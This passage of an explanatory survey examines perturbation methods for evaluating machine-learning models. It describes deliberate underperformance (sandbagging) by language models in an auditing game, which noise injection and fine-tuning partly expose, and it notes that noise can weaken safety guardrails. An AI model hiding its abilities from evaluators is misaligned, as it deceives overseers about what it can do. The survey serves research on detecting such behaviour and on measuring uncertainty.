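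An improvement also doesn't have to come from anything specific to the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains from copies of a model with frozen weights, where each copy adds its own fixed random numbers to the scores that determine the next token. In the Qwen reproduction, a random change that made the word "ANSWER" less likely at the start could have been enough to bring back the reasoning and raise the score. The paper doesn't rule out that better models also exist near the trained weights.

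### Noise as a way to elicit ability

A tester who wants to know what a model can do, rather than whether it is being deceptive, doesn't need to know why adding noise improved its score. If the original model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a noisy copy answers 60%, the original's score understates what the model can do after a small change to its weights. This conclusion requires the copy to score about as well on new questions, because the tester picked it for its high score on the old ones.

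Tice and colleagues drew up to 100 noise patterns at the best noise strength for a model. The highest score kept rising as they drew more, and in some cases it came close to the model's full performance. The number of patterns needed varied a lot between models and tests, so a tester can't tell in advance how many will be enough. The full procedure requires 500 runs of the test, which is practical for short multiple-choice questions but not for hacking exercises that take many steps.

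Training on a single correct solution worked better in the auditing game. After it, Cedar and Oak performed at least as well as they did with the password on every task where they were sandbagging. Like noise, it was a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it also raised the scores of honest models. For example, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B went from 61% to 71% on BIG-Bench Hard. The tic-tac-toe result may also reflect copying, since the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by repeating the solution's moves.

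Noise is therefore most useful when the tester has no correct solution to train on but can still grade the model's answers. This might be the case for a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a working attack on a program. The tester also needs to be able to change the weights, which *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) mentions as a drawback in its overview of detection methods. But the tester doesn't have to see the weights, so a developer could let an outside evaluator run the test without handing over the model.

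### What a noisy score implies about the released model

Released models run without added noise, so a score under noise doesn't predict how they will perform. Suppose a model gets 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge and a noisy copy gets 60%, a result confirmed on new questions. If the model underperforms only when the prompt looks like a test, its users may already have the higher level of ability. If the test prompts merely failed to draw out its full ability, users will get the lower level until someone finds a better prompt or trains the model further. Testing with noise doesn't distinguish these cases, but 60% is the safer basis for choosing safeguards in both.

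If adding noise doesn't improve a model's score, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden capabilities. Noise recovered only part of the missing performance in most of the auditing-game tasks, and it can fail for many seeds. A falling score is even weaker evidence, because strong enough noise degrades any model.

Safety training can also be less robust than it appears in ordinary use. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that internal noise made most of the open models they tested produce harmful output more often. Ordinary users won't necessarily see such output, but the finding would matter more if real changes to a model had the same effect as noise.

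A model's weights often change in practice. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, mention fine-tuning for particular tasks, periodic updates and adaptation while the model is in use. Engineers also compress models by rounding each weight to fewer bits.

Random noise probably resembles rounding more than any other change. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.07 and 0.07. Storing them with 4 bits each allows 16 values, about 0.0093 apart, and gives rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0027. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the standard deviation is about 0.00016. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the noise that most improved the MMLU scores of sandbagging versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had a σ of 0.0012 and 0.0004, respectively. Both values lie between the 4-bit and 8-bit standard deviations, so compressing a model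 by rounding its weights could plausibly change them by enough to matter.

But compression produces one fixed set of errors, whereas the improvement ratio is based on the best of 500 random sets. Compression software also often rounds the weights to change the model's outputs as little as possible on sample text. In this respect it is closer to the methods that look for harmless weight changes than to random noise.

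One result suggests that compression and added noise can have different effects. Tice and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B (the paper describes it as 8-bit but cites a 4-bit version). The model still underperformed when prompted to, and adding noise then raised its score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, depending on the test. Compression alone had therefore not removed the behaviour, though it might have weakened it, since the researchers didn't test the uncompressed model. A tester who knows which compressed version the developer will release can avoid this uncertainty by testing that version directly.

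Noise is a poor substitute for further training, because training moves the weights in a particular direction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of 8 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 89, but typically only about 0.001 along any single direction chosen in advance. A training update of length 1 in that direction goes about a thousand times as far along it, even though the update is much smaller overall. A model could therefore seem stable under a lot of random noise and still change sharply after a little training.

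In the auditing game, the effect of training depended heavily on the training data. Cedar improved by 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises after training on one solution to a GPQA science question. Training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's score on these exercises, but training on one solution to a hacking exercise raised it by 36 points. Training on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests didn't improve either model's scores and generally lowered them. A single noise test can't predict all of these outcomes.

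Bakman and colleagues show that a model can pass every test of its inputs and outputs and still behave very differently after one small weight update, so testing it more thoroughly before the update may not help. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model learns more by fine-tuning several copies on typical customer data and repeating the safety tests on each, though this covers only the kinds of training the developer thinks to try.

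## What the cases share, and when their readings fail

Most of the tests described so far rely on one of two inferences: that a perturbation can stand in for a real change in the data, or that disagreement among perturbed models measures epistemic uncertainty. The table compares six of these tests.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What the tester measures | Usual interpretation | What researchers checked it against |
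|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, reworded prompts | The input | The weights and, usually, the right answer | Accuracy at each severity | How well the model will handle changed data | Natural photographs for image models, but no natural prompts for language models |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are on | The input and the fitted weights | Spread of the outputs | Epistemic uncertainty | Unfamiliar images, wrong answers, and Bayesian posteriors of very small models |
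| Perturb-and-Correct | A hidden layer and the layer after it | Signals on the calibration data, approximately | Disagreement, or the uncertainty of the combined prediction | Behaviour that the training data left open | Unfamiliar images, questions and robot movements |
| TokUR | Query and key tables | The question and the written answer | Uncertainty at each token | Doubtful reasoning | Wrong answers and first wrong steps |
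| PFD | Part of a robot policy | The starting noise for the actions | Variance of the planned movements | Epistemic uncertainty and risk of failure | Failed runs |
| Noise against sandbagging | The weights | The questions and the prompt | Best noisy score relative to the original score | Hidden ability | The same model without the instruction or lock that makes it underperform |

Dropout is the only case where researchers compared the spread with a Bayesian posterior, the formal meaning of epistemic uncertainty. The other checks are against outcomes, such as a wrong answer or a dropped cup.

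### From a perturbation to a real shift

Corruption tests need a perturbation that resembles a real shift, because the tester uses accuracy in simulated fog, for example, to predict accuracy in real fog. Perturb-and-Correct, TokUR and PFD don't need this resemblance, because the tester applies them to the actual unfamiliar input, and the noise only has to make the answers vary where they are unreliable. Sandbagging tests don't need it either, because the tester is looking for ability that the model already has.

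Weight noise does need to resemble the real shift if a tester has no shifted data and takes stability under noise as evidence that the model will work elsewhere. Suppose a classifier computes +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and decides by the sign. A new camera lowers all these numbers by 1.2, so every cat is classified as a dog and accuracy falls to 50%. Random noise in these numbers with a standard deviation of 1.2 is about as large, but accuracy stays at about 80%, because half the time the noise moves the number away from the boundary. If the camera changed only a signal that the classifier doesn't use, accuracy would stay at 100%.

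The same σ can also have very different effects on two networks that behave identically. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by b. It gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But for an input of 1, adding 0.1 to b raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first version and to 2 in the second.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks whose loss rises less under small weight changes do better on new data, using sensitivity measures that adjust for such rescaling. The correlation was weak overall, and in several settings the more sensitive networks had lower error on shifted data. Sensitivity mostly followed training choices such as the learning rate, so the study doesn't show that sensitivity itself lowers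 error. But the results are a reason not to treat stability under weight noise as evidence of robustness to shifted data.

In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) directly measured how closely the image alterations used in training resembled those used in testing, by comparing how each moved images in a network's feature space. Networks handled a corruption better if they had trained on similar alterations, and methods that did well on the standard corruptions did worse on new ones chosen to differ from them. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial corruption carried over little to natural shifts.

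The closest equivalent for weight noise is Quint's ImageNet experiment. The noise mostly missed the directions that were best for detecting unfamiliar images, so it poorly imitated what made those images unusual.

There may also be no single pattern for noise to imitate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions in a vision transformer's activations that best separated ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand categories. When they kept only the best 32 directions, Mahalanobis distance detected ImageNet-OOD better but did worse on photographs of textures and wildlife. Noise that resembles one shift may therefore be a poor guide to another. Most of these images showed new kinds of object, though, so the result may not apply to familiar objects photographed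 with a new camera or in different weather.

### Whether the perturbed models are plausible

Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if each of the perturbed models could be right, given the training data. Taken literally, this condition is very strict. If noise raises a network's average training loss by 0.001 nats on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the log-probability of the data falls by 50 nats. The noisy network is then about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable than the original, assuming both were equally probable beforehand. A limit such as Quint's, which lets the ensemble lose half a percentage point of accuracy, is far looser.

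However, separately trained networks would usually fail this test too. Two training runs can easily differ by 0.001 nats, and a developer would accept either network. A more practical standard counts a model as plausible if a developer would have accepted it on the usual tests. Disagreement then measures how much an answer depends on choices that those tests can't distinguish between. But the models are no longer draws from a posterior, and their disagreement need not shrink with more data, as Osband pointed out for dropout.

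A tester has to examine each model separately, because averaging can hide damage. On ImageNet, the average loss was 0.848 for the original network and 0.805 for Quint's repaired ensemble. The loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction can't exceed its members' average loss, so this improvement doesn't show that each member was as good as the original. Lee and Har don't report how often their noisy robot policies would succeed if they controlled the robot. If these policies fail at familiar tasks, their disagreement could come from damage rather than from gaps in the demonstrations.

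### Whether they cover the alternatives

A set of plausible models can leave out the ones that matter. Perturbed versions of a single network all start from one solution and tend to keep its shortcuts. QUAM's search found disagreeing models that both dropout and ensembles had missed. Quint acknowledges that a shift may not increase disagreement.

This matters less if the tester only acts on high disagreement. A few plausible models that give different answers are enough to show that the choice of model matters for that input, even if thousands of others are missing. The tester would need much better coverage before taking low disagreement as a sign of safety.

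Kirsch gives another reason to be careful with low disagreement: averaging can hide differences between networks. He starts with ensembles of ensembles, where each group averages the predictions of its networks. If the groups are large, they all approach the same average, and the disagreement between them disappears even though the networks inside them still differ. Suppose the networks' probabilities for a yes/no question have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The mutual information is then about 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08 nats. Averaging the networks in groups of ten divides the variance by ten, so the mutual information between groups is about 0.008 nats.

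In one experiment, he trained networks on four points from a sine curve. He compared ten groups at a time and increased the size of each group from 1 to 64 networks. The estimated uncertainty fell steadily, even in the gaps between the points, although the data hadn't changed. He also divided 24 image networks into groups of up to twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about unfamiliar house numbers, and their disagreement became less useful for detecting those images. Part of the fall in disagreement comes from having only two groups at the largest size, which on its own roughly halves the estimate.

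Kirsch suggests that a large network may already act as an ensemble because its layers average many units. Several large networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, which would explain why disagreement fell as his digit classifiers became wider.

To test the idea, he trained ten masks on a single wide network, each keeping some of its rows and columns of weights and removing the rest. The training rewarded masks for fitting the digits and for differing from one another. On pictures of clothing, the ten sub-networks showed much of the disagreement of ten separately trained networks of the same width, with an average mutual information of 0.086 compared with 0.114.

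This doesn't prove that the wide network had been averaging those sub-networks all along, because the training rewarded differences and may have created some of the disagreement rather than uncovered it. The sub-networks also didn't improve detection. The entropy of their averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.838 for telling clothing from digits, slightly below the 0.843 of the original network's entropy. Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis and says others are possible.

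If a developer replaces a model with a wider one and the disagreement halves, the new model hasn't necessarily learned more about unfamiliar inputs, whichever explanation is right.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

Even plausible and varied models can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose K models predict f₁ to f_K for a true value y, and their average prediction is f̄. Then

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

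The last term is the models' disagreement, and the term before it is their shared error. If three models predict 6, 7 and 8 and the true value is 10, their average squared error is about 9.7. Disagreement accounts for only 0.7 of this, and the shared error for the other 9.

In practice, the two often rise together. Quint measured how closely uncertainty followed prediction error when her simulated robots took random actions. Perturb-and-Correct had the highest rank correlation in 7 of the 11 environments, and deep ensembles had the highest in the other 4. In two environments, she also compared the members' disagreement with how far the activations lay from those of the calibration data, and found rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.75. The correlations stayed between 0.69 and 0.86 within each level of shift, so they don't come only from the difference between familiar and shifted data.

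But her detection scores for robots use the total predicted variance, which includes each network's own estimate of its error as well as the disagreement between networks. Some of the success at detecting shifts could therefore come from those estimates.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that better uncertainty estimates would not solve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, not whether the input comes from the training distribution, so it can be low for an unfamiliar input or high for a familiar one.

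One of their examples is a classifier that separates cars from trucks. Suppose it has learned a single feature f, which is near −4 for cars and near 4 for trucks, and gives "truck" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). It is then about 98% confident for both kinds of vehicle. It didn't have to recognise fur or legs to separate them, so if a photograph of a dog happens to have an f of 4, the classifier is 98% confident that the dog is a truck. Networks trained with other seeds may learn nearly the same feature and give 97% or 99%, so the predictions in an ensemble would hardly differ. More photographs of cars and trucks would make the estimate of f more precise, but they wouldn't train the networks to recognise dogs.

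When Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. Even a good classifier should be uncertain about some familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

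Li and colleagues go further and claim that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With unlimited training data on cars and trucks, the posterior would shrink to a single model and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including a dog, which would still be outside the training distribution. To illustrate this, they fitted only the last layer of a network, with an approximate posterior, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse.

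That argument holds only if unlimited familiar data would determine the model's output on every input. This is plausible for a last layer on fixed features but doubtful for a whole network. In the two-unit layer from the Perturb-and-Correct example, the two signals are always equal in the training data. No number of such examples determines the output where the signals differ, so an exact posterior would remain uncertain there. For the same reason, it could remain uncertain about dogs. Methods used in practice may still miss this uncertainty.

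Some differences between familiar and unfamiliar images may also disappear before they reach the perturbed layer, and noise added there can't restore them. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final activations of both kinds of image, which gave it information that no ordinary detector has. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below perfect, even with their largest vision transformer. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better and earlier layers may contain more information.

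How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to detect. A robot doesn't need to raise an alarm about an unfamiliar cup that it can handle. In Lee and Har's tests, distance from familiar activations detected failures very well under one shift, with an AUROC of 0.948. Under another shift the AUROC was 0.362, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance, so distance was a misleading sign of failure.

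Li and colleagues also distinguish coping with a shift from detecting it, and show that the two goals can conflict. They trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of outlying images. The training improved its detection of most new kinds of object but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or newly collected images.

### Disputes over the aleatoric–epistemic split

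Other researchers question whether total uncertainty can be divided into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information doesn't behave as a measure of ignorance should. Suppose someone knows nothing about a yes/no question and considers every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which the formula assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and 0.28 to the epistemic part. If the person instead knows that the probability is either 0 or 1, and considers both equally likely, the epistemic part is 1 bit. The formula therefore gives a higher score for ignorance to someone who has ruled out almost every probability than to someone who has ruled out none.

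Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how far additional data could reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. On that reading, the result makes sense, because learning the true probability would remove all uncertainty about the outcome if that probability must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be 0.5. Mutual information then works well for deciding which data to collect, provided that the training procedure responds to new data in a roughly Bayesian way, but that doesn't make it the right quantity for warning of failures.

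Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues object more broadly in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities, including how spread out the data are, how well a model predicts and how much its uncertainty would fall with more data. The popular formulas can estimate these quantities poorly, though they may still help with choosing data.

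The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of the two. TokUR had a similar problem, since its aleatoric score was often the better of the two at detecting wrong answers.

Methods are also hard to compare because they often measure uncertainty differently. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) points out that Bayesian models often come with mutual information and deep ensembles with variance. The thesis proposes describing predictions by credal sets, which contain the probabilities that a model does not rule out. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, the credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.7, and its width indicates the uncertainty. The tester doesn't have to decide how likely each model is, but the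 range still depends on which models the tester found. If every model confidently labels a dog as a truck, the set will be narrow even though the models are wrong.

A tester can avoid much of this dispute by naming the quantity measured, for example "variance of the planned movements under weight noise of strength 0.1", which anyone can check. Calling this variance epistemic uncertainty adds claims about plausibility and coverage that need their own evidence.

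### What a sound report states

A report should give results over a range of noise strengths, from too weak to change anything to strong enough to clearly damage the model. TokUR and PFD were useful only within a limited range, and reporting a single favourable value would have hidden this. The report should also state how large the noise is compared with the weights, because the same σ is a larger relative change in a network with smaller weights.

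Alongside each result, readers need the perturbed models' individual and average performance on familiar data. Without these figures, they can't tell whether the result reflects the model's uncertainty or damage from the perturbation. For a robot, this means running each noisy policy on some ordinary tasks in simulation. For a language model, it means having the noisy copies answer questions themselves instead of only scoring an answer that the original model wrote.

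The tester should choose the settings before looking at the shifted data, and report how they were chosen. On CIFAR-10, Quint tried 54 combinations of layer, noise strength and calibration sample on each of three networks and chose between them using familiar images. Searching all the combinations led to the same choice as adjusting one setting at a time, so the result didn't depend on the order of the search. If the choice requires examples of failure, as it did for PFD, the report should list them among the method's requirements. Choosing settings in advance prevents the tester from picking whichever strength happened to suit the test, but it doesn't guarantee success, as Perturb-and-Correct's uneven results on Humanoid show.

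Perturbation scores need to be compared with a simple baseline, because many lose much of their advantage when they are. Suitable baselines include the model's own confidence, the length of the answer or run, and the distance from the training activations. The comparison is fair only if the tester tunes and combines all the scores in the same way. Much of TokUR's apparent lead came from summing one score over an answer while averaging another.

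Finally, the test should include several natural shifts, such as images from another hospital or prompts written by real users, and report each result separately, because the activations that reveal one shift may not reveal another. The random actions of Quint's robots are a severe test, but a robot in use is more likely to encounter a slippery floor or a worn joint. For sandbagging, the equivalent of a natural shift is a model that someone else has trained to hide its ability, like those in the auditing game.
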